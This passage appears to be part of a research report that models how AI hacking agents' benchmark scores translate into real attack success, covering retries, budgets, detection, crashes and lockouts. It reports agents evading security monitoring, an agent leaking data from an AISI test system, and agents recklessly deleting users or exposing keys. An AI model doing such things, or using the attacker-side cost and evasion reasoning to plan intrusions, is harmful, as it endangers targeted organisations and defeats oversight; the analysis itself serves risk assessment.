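| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 (38%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | Not stated |
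| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | One |
| SRE-Bench | 99.2% | 68.7% | Any of four |
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | Best of five, with credit for partial progress |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's 100% on ExploitBench and 88.0% on SRE-Bench in the same column of its results table, so a reader could easily take both for single-attempt scores. ExploitBench tests whether an agent can turn known flaws in a browser component into exploits, and OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. On a new version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

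Irregular reports that Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol solved 14% to 17% of each group. Neither model solved any of the seven "elite" challenges. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, perhaps because Irregular has to predict the difficulty before any model has tried them. Without knowing the number of attempts or the budget, readers can't interpret the 38% as either pass@1 or pass@k. It does show that Astra can complete many of these attacks, and far more than Sol.

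Most attackers don't have access to a model with its safeguards off. In the public version of the SRE-Bench test, which limited each run to 500 steps and six hours, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions, largely because it often refused on safety grounds. It fully solved 149 of the 181, or 82.3%, which would fall to 57% if the missing results counted as failures. Among the graded runs, Astra cost $13.50 on average, or about $16 per fully solved version, while Sol cost $42.50 on average, or about $135 per fully solved version.

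The token limit on each run also affects the score. AISI and Irregular tested recent models on some of their private hacking tasks, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per run. An average run at the higher limit cost only about $10.

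McFadyen and colleagues examined AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The agents in those runs received feedback on whether they had succeeded, so the results apply best to attackers who have a good verifier.

Larger budgets have diminishing returns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each gain cost about twice as much as the one before. The expected cost per success fell at first, as runs became long enough to succeed, then rose as more of the money went to runs that were already stuck. An attacker who wants the cheapest exploit would stop runs near the point where that cost is lowest, but evaluators who want to know what a model can do at all have to let runs continue past that point.

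The cost per success also rises with the spending limit when budgets are smaller. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, three times on each of 39 hacking challenges. It succeeded in 76.1% of runs with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. By Irregular's definition, the cost per success rose from about $0.34 to $0.48, and the additional successes cost about $1.53 each. The paper reports figures three times as high, $1.03 and $1.45 per solve, apparently because it divides the cost of all three passes by the number of challenges solved in an average pass.

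### One long run or many short ones

An attacker with $100 could pay for 50 runs at $2 each or ten at $10. If the $2 runs succeed 5% of the time and the $10 runs 20%, the chance of at least one success is 92.3% with the $2 runs and 89.3% with the $10 runs, so the choice hardly matters. But if the task takes more than $2 worth of work, all 50 of the $2 runs will fail.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside hacking, spending the same total budget on either one long run or ten runs a tenth as long. Splitting the budget raised the score on difficult medical conversations from 50.1% to 78.4%. The gains were much smaller on tasks where the agent's work builds up over time. Scores rose from 65.7% to 72.0% for command-line tasks and from 67.3% to 70.1% for software engineering, and splitting helped only near the largest budgets tested. Newer models generally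 gained less from splitting.

Writing an exploit is probably more like command-line work than like answering medical questions, because the agent has to build on what it has already learned about the program. That suggests giving each run a large budget before adding more runs. However, McFadyen and colleagues didn't compare longer runs with more runs on hacking tasks, and for all five benchmarks they counted the ten short runs as a success if any of them succeeded. An attacker without a verifier would gain less from splitting the budget.

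Within a long run, the agent can test an exploit, see it fail and use what it learned in the next version, whereas separate runs start again from nothing. For rehearsed steps, total spending is therefore a fairer unit than the number of runs. A fair comparison of two agents looks at how likely each is to produce a confirmed exploit for the same amount of money, however it divides the work. For live steps, spending isn't enough, because the number of contacts with the target also matters.

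The size of an attempt varies widely between tests. In Huang and colleagues' test, each specialised agent could take at most 30 steps. When OpenAI tested Astra on a hardened browser, it let the model use up to 64 helper agents at once. OpenAI reports that Astra had a working chain of exploits after 29 hours, but experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the released browser. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploits to the official version. If only a fresh start counts as a new attempt, all 41 hours could be a single attempt.

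## What a failed attempt costs on a live system

A failed attempt on an offline copy costs the attacker only money and time. On a live target it can also end the attack, and the chance that it does is the loss probability. This can happen in four ways:

- the defender notices the attempt and responds in time
- the target crashes and stays down
- the login system locks the account
- the attacker loses the access or the flaw that the attack depended on

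Many failures have none of these effects. If each failure has a 1% chance of ending the attack, the attack ends after about 100 failures on average, compared with two if the chance is 50%.

### Detection

Most failed attempts leave some record, such as a line in a log or an alert from security software. The record ends the attack only if somebody reads it, acts before the attacker reaches the goal, and manages to shut the attacker out. As a rough formula,

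chance that detection ends the attack = v × t × s.

The chance that detection ends the attack after a failed attempt is v × t × s, where v is the chance that monitoring flags the attempt, t is the chance that someone reacts in time, and s is the chance that the reaction works. If these are 80%, 25% and 50%, detection ends the attack after 10% of failures. Flagging every attempt would raise this only to 12.5%, while doubling the chance of a timely reaction would raise it to 20%.

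Defenders can respond quickly to an attack. On 28 July 2026, monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving one of its test systems, and the team running the test began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour. But AISI was running the agent and could stop it directly. A company under attack first has to find the intruder, and if the agent needs only half an hour, it will finish before an hour-long response does.

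Detection doesn't end the attack if nobody reads the record or the response is incomplete. For example, a defender might delete a malicious file without realising that the attacker also has a working password.

### Crashes

A crash can draw attention to an attack that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, as happened with BlueKeep. BlueKeep is a flaw in the Remote Desktop feature of some older versions of Windows that lets an attacker take over a machine without logging in. Microsoft released a fix in May 2019. On 6 September that year, the makers of Metasploit, a toolkit for authorised break-in tests, published an exploit for the flaw. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) warned that the target would crash if the user chose the wrong settings or if something interrupted the exploit, such as a security product cutting the connection.

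Microsoft (2019) saw crashes of the Remote Desktop service rise from 10 to 100 a day, starting on the day of the release. Criminals then used the exploit to install cryptocurrency-mining software. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont had set up decoy machines to catch BlueKeep attacks, and the first crashed on 23 October. According to Tech Monitor, all but one of the decoys crashed and rebooted with increasing frequency over the following weeks. TechTarget's *First BlueKeep attacks in the wild may be dark portents* reports that Beaumont recognised the cause on 2 November, after the decoys had crashed 66 times.

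Beaumont sent the data from a crash to the security company Kryptos Logic. The company's *BlueKeep (CVE 2019-0708) exploitation spotted in the wild* (2019) describes finding more than 19,000 memory entries of a type that normally numbers under 100, and code that matched Metasploit's. Microsoft warned that BlueKeep attacks can leave no obvious traces, so a more reliable exploit might have stayed hidden longer.

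The individual crashes did the attackers little harm, because the decoys came back up and could be hit again. The attack was recognized once in 66 crashes, or about 1.5% per crash, on machines that existed to catch it. Most owners would probably investigate a crash less carefully than Beaumont did. However, this is a single case, and Microsoft's security software had been able to detect the exploit since early September, so attempts against its customers may have fared much worse.

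The crashes also show how rehearsal can mislead. According to a press report copied on geeks.fyi (2019), Sean Dillon, one of the exploit's developers, traced the crashes to a patch for Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors. Dillon's own test machine didn't have the patch, so the exploit hadn't crashed it.

Crashes can be hard to interpret because both attacks and ordinary bugs cause them. *What's in a (Nick)name*, by the phone security company iVerify, describes rare crashes in the iPhone's messaging software that the company reads as possible traces of spyware. In crash data collected from nearly 50,000 devices between April 2024 and January 2025, these crashes made up less than 0.001% of the logs and appeared only on the phones of likely targets, such as government officials, campaign staff and journalists. A senior EU official received a threat warning from Apple about 30 days after one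 such crash. On another phone, something emptied several message folders 20 seconds after the crash, though iVerify accepts that the cause could be harmless. The company has "moderate confidence" that the crashes indicate attempted attacks.

Apple disagrees. Its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, calls the flaw a "conventional software bug" in Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025) and says Apple knows of no credible sign of an attack. iVerify's pattern is suggestive, but it rests on very few phones. SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* reports six suspected targets, four of them with signs of this flaw. Even if iVerify is right, the crashes helped expose the attackers only months later. Neither account describes anyone stopping an attack in progress because of a crash.

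A crash ends the attack if the target stays down until someone investigates and repairs it. If the service restarts by itself and nobody looks into the cause, the attacker gets another try.

### How Metasploit ranks exploits

Metasploit gives each exploit a rank that reflects its reliability and its risk to the target. The table paraphrases the definitions in Metasploit's documentation.

| Rank | Meaning |
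|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service |
| Great | Has a default target, and detects the right target or checks its version first |
| Good | Has a default target that fits the most common case, but doesn't detect the target |
| Normal | Otherwise reliable, but needs a less common version that it can't reliably detect |
| Average | Generally unreliable or difficult, but works at least 50% of the time on common platforms |
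| Low | Works less than 50% of the time on common platforms |
| Manual | Works 15% of the time or less and mostly just crashes the target, or needs special configuration |

Rapid7 (2012) described the top two ranks as safe to use on production systems (those a business relies on). "Safe" here means that the exploit is unlikely to break anything. An exploit ranked Excellent can still fill the target's logs with evidence.

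The ranks are hard to turn into probabilities because only the lowest three include a success rate, and Manual covers two situations. A code listing on Code Climate shows the BlueKeep exploit ranked Manual. That might mean it rarely works, or only that the user has to enter the target's details by hand, which Rapid7 said was necessary.

The separate labels that Metasploit requires for new exploits are more useful for estimating losses. They show whether a crashed service or machine restarts or stays down, and whether the exploit leaves signs in the logs or may lock accounts. Another label marks exploits that may fail on the first attempt. The labels don't give probabilities, but an assessor can use them to identify which losses to consider.

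### Lockouts

A lockout stops an agent from continuing to guess an account's password. Suppose the agent has a list of 1,000 equally likely passwords, one of which is correct, and the account locks after ten failures. The agent has a 1% chance of getting in. If it doesn't notice the lockout, it may try the other 990 passwords and wrongly rule out the correct one, because a locked account can reject even the correct password. In a test that resets the account whenever the agent asks, the same agent would eventually succeed.

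*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) tested an agent on a simulated company network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. To prevent lockouts, the agent was told not to try large numbers of passwords against any one account. The study therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have avoided lockouts without that instruction.

An account that locks on the tenth failure always allows nine failures first. If an evaluator modeled this limit as a 10% loss probability per guess, about 61% of simulated attacks would end before the tenth guess. Capping the number of guesses, as NIST's rules do, is more accurate for logins.

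Some lockouts are temporary and only slow the attacker down. A lockout can also lead to detection if the account's real user can't log in and complains. An attacker who already has the right password or an exploit that bypasses the login doesn't risk a lockout.

### Lost access

An attacker may depend on something the defender can take away, such as a stolen password. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) describes an AI agent looking for flaws in an online service as part of a bug-bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The agent found a working API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service. It then uploaded a file containing the key to the same service, and the key ended up in the service's logs. The key was replaced within hours, which made the agent's discovery useless.

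The defender can also patch the flaw, but a patch helps only once the target's owner installs it. Rapid7 reported that scans were still finding just over a million machines exposed to BlueKeep almost four months after Microsoft released the patch. Attackers can also benefit from the delay before a patch is released. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model found a recent fix in a program's public source code and inferred that the installed version probably still had the flaw. It completed its exploit five hours after the developers added the fix and four days before they released it to users.

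Defenders apply patches of this kind on their own schedule, whether or not the attacker has failed. The patches limit the time available for an attack, but they don't belong in the loss probability, which covers only what a failed attempt causes.

A failed attempt can also reveal a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about, and the resulting patch may protect every other target. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use a secret exploit, given that using it now may make it unusable later. The model uses two probabilities, which Help Net Security explains in *Equation determines the optimal moment for a cyber attack*. "Stealth" is the chance that the exploit remains usable in the next period if the attacker uses it now, and "persistence" is the chance that it remains usable if the attacker waits. If persistence is 95% a month and stealth is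 80%, using the exploit lowers its chance of remaining usable the next month by 15 percentage points.

According to Threatpost, Axelrod and Iliev's benchmark for stealth was an estimate that attacks using unknown flaws last 312 days on average. If exposure were equally likely every day, an exploit in use would have about a 9% chance of being exposed within 30 days. But that average can include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, and it covers whole campaigns, many of which presumably worked well. A failed attempt that crashes the target could expose the flaw much sooner.

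None of this matters to an attacker using a well-known flaw against an owner who never installs patches, because a failed attempt reveals nothing new.

### How discreet AI agents are

Dawson and Wood's benchmark is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether hacking agents avoid attention. It has 14 tasks based on 11 mistakes that agents made in real security work. Each task has a discreet solution and a reckless one. In a task about a flaw in an account system, for example, Trinity Large Thinking showed that the flaw existed by creating one harmless test account. GPT-5.6 Sol showed this by changing an existing administrator's account, and then deleted all five users.

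The researchers aimed to run each of eight models five times on each task. They repeated some runs after technical errors and scored 771 runs in total, between 69 and 119 per model. Three AI models judged each run by majority vote. The last column in the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Solved | Solved discreetly | Share of solved runs that were discreet |
|---|---|---|---|
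| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 53.8% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 52.5% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 86.6% | 50.4% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.2% | 41.1% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47.1% | 40.0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.6% | 35.7% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.8% | 34.8% | 55% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 40.9% | 34.8% | 85% |
| All runs | 68.4% | 43.8% | 64% |

No model solved the task discreetly in more than 54% of its runs. The two models that solved the fewest tasks were the most discreet when they succeeded, perhaps partly because they mostly solved tasks where discretion was easy. Every model was discreet in every run of one task, while another task had a solve rate of 70.4% but no discreet solutions. A different mix of tasks could therefore change the scores substantially.

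The agents' instructions didn't mention discretion, so the scores show how they behave by default. A real attacker would probably ask for discretion. Dawson and Wood say that agents in real security work have made such mistakes even when told not to, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much such an instruction helps. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have lowered its scores.

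The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which were also among the models tested. They were unanimous on 87.9% of the runs, but no human experts checked whether they were right. The runs also had no real detection system, so nobody knows which of the reckless actions would have triggered an alarm. Some of the rules concern harm more than secrecy. For example, a criminal might not mind deleting a company's accounts, although somebody would probably notice.

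These results cover only successful runs, which is their biggest limitation for estimating the loss probability. An agent that fails may have tried many more things, and attracted more attention, than one that quickly finds the answer. Across all models, the judges flagged at least one serious lapse in 36% of the solved runs. An assessor could use that as a rough figure for how often an agent does something noticeable, but would then have to estimate how often the defender notices and stops it.

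Irregular has tested more recent models on what it calls "evasion" tasks, which involve avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The average success rate on these tasks rose only from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, while the rate for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. The table adds scores from Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which covers the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex, and from its first report on Sol.

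| Model | Evasion | Finding and exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 49% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 56% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra report | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 100% |

Sol's evasion score differs by five points between the two reports, so Astra's one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. Astra's 15-point gain in exploitation is stronger evidence, because Sol's two exploitation scores differ by only six points. Astra solved 20 of the suite's 22 tasks at least once. It scored 100% in both categories other than evasion, so the two tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks.

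These results suggest that newer models have become much better at exploiting flaws without becoming much better at staying hidden. But Irregular doesn't say how many evasion tasks or runs there were, and a failed evasion task doesn't necessarily mean that a real defender would have responded. A 52% evasion score therefore doesn't imply a 48% loss probability.

Agents can also disrupt the systems they attack. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Ho ran four models once each on a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant, with 30 minutes per run. Claude Haiku found 15 of the 21 known flaws, the most of any model. During its runs, the website passed 65% of its availability checks and the plant passed 17%. The plant could also fail a check because of unsafe chemical levels, so the 17% may not mean it crashed. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 10 flaws, and both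 of its targets passed every check. The pilot is too small to show how often agents cause disruption, but a real owner would be unlikely to miss disruption on that scale.

### Choosing a low, middle and high loss probability

An evaluator should first rule out the losses that don't apply to the target. Suppose a criminal group plans to exploit a publicly known flaw in a company's VPN appliance. The exploit doesn't use the login page, so failed attempts won't cause a lockout, and because the flaw is already public, they reveal nothing new about it. The remaining risks are that a failed attempt crashes the appliance or is detected.

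The evaluator can measure crashes on a copy of the system. If 2 of 50 failed attempts crash the copy, the best estimate of the chance that a failed attempt causes a crash is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Detection depends on the company's staff, so measuring it requires an authorised exercise on the real network. If 3 of 10 failed attempts lead the defenders to stop the attack, the estimated chance of being stopped after a failed attempt is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

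If the four losses are independent, they combine as follows:

loss probability = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − c)(1 − l)(1 − a).

Here d, c, l and a are the chances that a failed attempt ends the attack through detection, a crash, a lockout or lost access.

| Loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7% | 30% | 65% |
| Crash | 0.5% | 4% | 14% |
| Lockout | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lost access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
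| Combined | 7% | 33% | 70% |

The losses aren't fully independent, because a crash may be what alerts the defender. The overlap hardly matters in this example, because the combined middle value must be between 30%, the larger of the two losses, and 34%, their sum. Most of the uncertainty comes from having watched the defenders respond only ten times.

Often nobody has run such an exercise. The values below are starting points based on judgement, and any evidence about the actual target should replace them.

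| Target | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that restarts by itself and that nobody watches closely | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Company server whose alerts staff read in working hours | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Network that security staff watch day and night | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The middle value for the first row is close to the 1.5% from the BlueKeep decoys. The ranges for the other two rows are wide because there is less evidence for them. The correct value may rise during an attack, because a defender who has seen one failure may watch more closely for the next.

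The loss probability has to use the same unit as the success rate, usually a complete run of the agent. If a run includes 50 failed contacts with the target, each with a 1% chance of ending the attack, the loss probability for the run is about 39%. An evaluator who entered 1% for the run would underestimate the loss probability by a factor of almost 40.

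## Calculating the chance of success when a failure can end the attack

An assessor who has a success rate and a loss probability for the same live step can combine them in one formula. Let p be the chance that a live attempt succeeds, and b the loss probability. Inputs in this section are illustrative unless the text cites a source.

Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

- success, with chance p
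- a failure that ends the attack, with chance (1 − p)b
- a failure after which the attacker can try again, with chance q = (1 − p)(1 − b)

To succeed on exactly the third attempt, the attacker must fail twice without losing the attack and then succeed, which has a chance of pq². Adding up the chances of succeeding on each attempt from the first to the kth gives

p + pq + pq² + … + pq^(k−1) = p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q).

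Since 1 − q equals p + b − pb,

success within k attempts = p[1 − ((1 − p)(1 − b))^k] / (p + b − pb).

If failures never end the attack (b = 0), the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is pass@k. If every failure ends it (b = 1), the formula reduces to p, which is pass@1. As k grows, the chance of success approaches p/(p + b − pb), which no number of attempts can exceed.

The same formula appeared earlier for a verifier that mistakes some failures for successes. In that case, a false confirmation ended the attacker's search, much as the defender does here.

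The table shows the results for an agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts.

| Loss probability | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 38.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

At a loss probability of 20%, the attack lasts about four attempts on average, so an attacker willing to make 50 attempts is hardly more likely to succeed than one who stops at ten.

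The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding depends on how p, the chance that a try succeeds, compares with b, the chance that a failed try ends the attack. When both are small and equal, the attacker has roughly an even chance. If b is ten times p, the chance is about one in 11. Even a tiny b therefore matters for an exploit like regreSSHion, which worked on about 0.005% of tries. If each failed try had a 0.1% chance of getting the attacker blocked for good, the chance of eventual success would be at most 4.8%.

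*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent on one attempt if failed attempts change the target's state, for example by locking accounts, and on repeated attempts if the attacker can reset the target. Many live targets fall between these two cases. For the agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt and a 20% chance that each failure ends the attack, pass@1 is about a quarter of the actual chance of success, and pass@50 is more than four times that chance.

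### The overstatement shrinks as agents become reliable

The next table gives the ceiling for agents of different reliability. Its loss probabilities are the low, middle and high starting values suggested earlier for a network that security staff watch day and night.

| Success rate per attempt | b = 20% | b = 50% | b = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.8% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 46.2% | 34.9% |
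| 60% | 88.2% | 75.0% | 65.2% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 94.7% | 91.8% |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time rarely needs a second attempt, so it hardly matters which score the assessor uses. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the agent's chance of success is 97.8%, while its pass@50 is practically 100%.

The 30% and 60% rows match two results from AISI's 32-step company network. Claude Mythos Preview initially finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the model. If those were the true success rates, the chance of success within five attempts would rise from 83.2% to 99.0% for an attacker who can't lose access, and from 45.9% to 75.0% for one with a 50% chance of losing access after each failure. The second increase is almost twice as large in percentage points. Repeated-attempt scores can therefore understate progress in reliability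 because they are already close to 100%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of either success rate.

### Rehearsing first

Suppose the 5% agent can work on an offline copy with a reliable verifier. Fifty attempts give it a 92.3% chance of producing a working exploit. If the carry-over rate is 80%, the chance that the exploit also works on its first live use is 92.3% × 80%, or 73.8%. Making all 50 attempts on the live target, with a loss probability of 20%, gives a 20.8% chance of success. In this example, rehearsing offline gives the higher chance of success as long as the carry-over rate is above about 23%.

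The 73.8% figure is for a single live attempt. Retrying can raise the carry-over rate. In the earlier example, that rate was 48% for one use, based on an 80% chance that the target matches the copy and a 60% chance that the exploit works on a matching machine. If the attacker keeps using the exploit and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the 60% rises to 88.2%, as in the table above, and the carry-over rate rises to 70.6%. The carry-over rate can't exceed 80%, the chance of a match. After including the 92.3% chance of having an exploit, the attacker's chance of success is 44.3% with one use and 65.2% with retries.

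### Getting caught during an attack that would have worked

Defenders can also stop an attempt that is going well, which the calculation so far leaves out, and a long attack gives them many chances to do so. If an attack takes 32 actions, as many as there are steps in AISI's network, and each has a 3% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, the chance of finishing is 0.97^32, or 37.7%. *Defense in Depth*, a 2019 paper, calculates the chance of staying undetected in the same way, by multiplying the chances of getting past each defence unnoticed.

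If getting caught always ends the attack, the assessor can multiply the result of the main formula by s, the chance that nobody stops an otherwise successful attempt. For example, an agent with a 60% success rate and a 50% loss probability has a ceiling of 75.0%, which falls to 28.3% when s is 37.7%.

The assessor should make this correction only if p comes from a test without active defenders, because a success rate measured against defenders already counts the attempts they stopped as failures.

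The loss probability also has to be consistent with the risk per action and the length of the run, so it can't be low if runs are long and noisy. If each action carries a 3% chance of getting the attacker caught, a failed run that gives up after eight actions has a 21.6% chance of ending the attack. A run that fails only after all 32 actions has a 62.3% chance.

Sometimes the time an attacker spends inside a network matters more than the number of actions. *Defense in Depth* suggests assuming a constant detection rate when there is no reason to think the attacker becomes easier or harder to spot over time. AISI estimates that a human would take 20 hours on its network. At a detection rate of 0.05 per hour, that attacker has a 36.8% chance of staying undetected, while an agent that finishes in two hours has a 90.5% chance. The agent loses this advantage if alarms respond to what it does rather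 than how long it stays.

### The cost of replacing lost access

Some attackers can buy or find their way back in after losing access. Their question is what a success costs. If each attempt costs c and lost access costs A to replace, the average cost of an attempt is c + (1 − p)bA, because a fraction (1 − p)b of attempts end in a loss. The attacker needs 1/p attempts per success on average, so

expected cost per success = [c + (1 − p)bA] / p.

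In the Irregular example described earlier, a run cost $3.81 and succeeded 1.7% of the time, for an expected cost of $224 per success. If the agent had to make the same attempts on a live system, with a loss probability of 20% and a cost of $1,000 to replace lost access, the expected cost would rise to about $11,800. The attacker would lose access between 11 and 12 times per success on average, and replacing it would account for about 98% of the total. If A, the cost of each replacement, exceeds about $19, the attacker spends more on replacing access than on running the agent.

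Reliability affects the cost of a success even more than the chance of success. At a 50% success rate, with the other inputs unchanged, a success costs about $208. Rehearsing offline also saves most of the money. If the attacker spends $224 developing each exploit offline, and 80% work on first live use, the expected cost is about $330. This assumes that the attacker develops a new exploit after each live failure and that the new one has the same 80% chance of working.

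Some losses are much larger than the price of new access. Irregular notes that a state that fails in an attack on a sensitive system may face legal or political consequences. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models a company that attacks a competitor by flooding its systems with traffic. Each attack has an average 0.2% chance of exposing the company, and exposure would cost it an average of €2.43 million in legal costs, compensation and damage to its reputation. The expected cost of exposure is therefore €4,860 per attack, more than a thousand times the cost of Irregular's run. In this model, exposure adds a cost but doesn't stop the attacks, so the 0.2% is not a loss probability.

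### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

The main formula assumes that p and b stay the same throughout the attack. The table shows the results when one or both change, starting from a success rate of 5% and a loss probability of 20%, with up to 50 attempts.

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 20.8% |
| The attacker learns: p rises by 5 percentage points after each failure | 44.6% |
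| The defender grows more alert: b rises by 20 percentage points after each failure | 11.9% |
| Both | 22.1% |
| Some failures repeat: p is 10% on half of all targets and zero on the rest | 17.9% |

There is some evidence that agents can learn from failed runs. Wei and colleagues had a 2024 model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, rewrite its own instructions after each failure. On a set of 36 beginner-level challenges, it solved more this way than when it restarted with the original instructions. The agent could reset those challenges, though, so the result doesn't show how much an agent would learn on a live target before somebody stopped it.

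An attacker can also improve the agent before the attack. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, which raised its score on challenges outside the training set. When a single failure may end the attack, raising p in advance helps the attacker more than being allowed to retry.

A defender who has seen one failure may look harder for the next. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) models an attack as a game in which both sides can learn, and an attacker may give up because the defender's detection keeps improving. In the table, the attacker's learning and the defender's almost cancel out, but only because of the numbers chosen. An assessor who expects one side to learn faster should calculate the chances attempt by attempt instead of using the formula.

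Retries help less when the agent can't attack some targets at all, but the effect is smaller when failures often end the attack. In the table's last row, the chance of success falls only from 20.8% to 17.9%, because the attack usually ends after a few attempts anyway. When failures never ended the attack, the chance fell from 92.3% to 49.7% with the same mix of targets.

The effect can be much larger in real data. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, on 50 challenges. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs (16%) but solved only 12 of the challenges. With a loss probability of 20%, applying the formula to the average success rate gives a ceiling of about 50%. If every challenge had the same number of runs, the model succeeded in about 69% of its runs on the 12 it solved. Applying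 the formula to those 12 and counting the other 38 as impossible gives an overall chance of at most about 22%. Assessors should therefore apply the formula to each task separately and average the results.

The largest uncertainty is often the loss probability, b. For a company server whose alerts staff read in working hours, the starting values suggested earlier were 2%, 10% and 30%. With these values, the agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 70.4%, 34.5% and 14.9% chance of success respectively, if allowed up to 50 attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a chance between 96% and 100% with all three values.

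If the three values of the loss probability, b, seem equally likely, the assessor should average the three results, which gives 39.9%. Averaging the values of b first and using the formula once gives only 27.3%. The first figure is higher because the low value of b raises the chance of success by more than the high value reduces it.

Measurements of b can also mislead. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that an attacking agent told to be stealthy still scanned the network and guessed passwords noisily, so the defending agent detected it easily. The paper warns that this result probably overstates how well the defence would detect a more careful attacker.

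### How published risk models handle attempts and detection

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, comes closest to the loss model. One of Lohn's models has an attacker who must break n defences. Each try at a defence works with chance p, and a broken defence stays broken. Each failed try has a chance d of detection, after which the defender removes the attacker and repairs everything. Lohn gives the chance of breaking all the defences undetected as

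(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

The exponent is the average number of failures. The formula therefore treats every attacker as having average luck, when some get through after far fewer failures and so have a much better chance of staying undetected. Averaging over every possible number of failures gives

[p / (p + d − pd)]^n,

which for a single defence is the ceiling in the loss model. If p and d are both 5%, Lohn's formula gives 38% for one defence, and the exact calculation gives 51%.

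The gap grows with each defence. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences, again with p and d at 5%. Lohn puts the chance that at least one gets through at "less than 5%", but the exact calculation gives about 99%. Bringing it below 5% would take 22 defences. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, because each extra defence in this example roughly halves an attacker's chance, so a defender can offset a doubling of the number of attackers with about one more defence.

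Other models estimate the harm from many attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score is of little use for estimating risk without evidence of how often attackers would use the capability and how much harm would follow. They point out that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, although AI models could already write phishing emails.

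The research organisation SaferAI tries to include these factors. Its general method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), multiplies the frequency of attacks by their chance of success and the resulting harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack and splits frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), splits frequency the same way.

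Their most detailed example is a ten-person ransomware group that breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals their data and encrypts their files. Without help from AI, the group makes about 200 attempts a year (range 75 to 500). An attempt starts when the group launches an exploit at a vulnerable system, so scanning for targets doesn't count. There are eight steps from breaking in to copying the data out, and their most likely chances of success include 60% for initial access, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for moving between machines. Multiplying all eight chances gives about 8%, or roughly 16 successful thefts a year. This is a rough check, because the full model samples from the whole range for each step.

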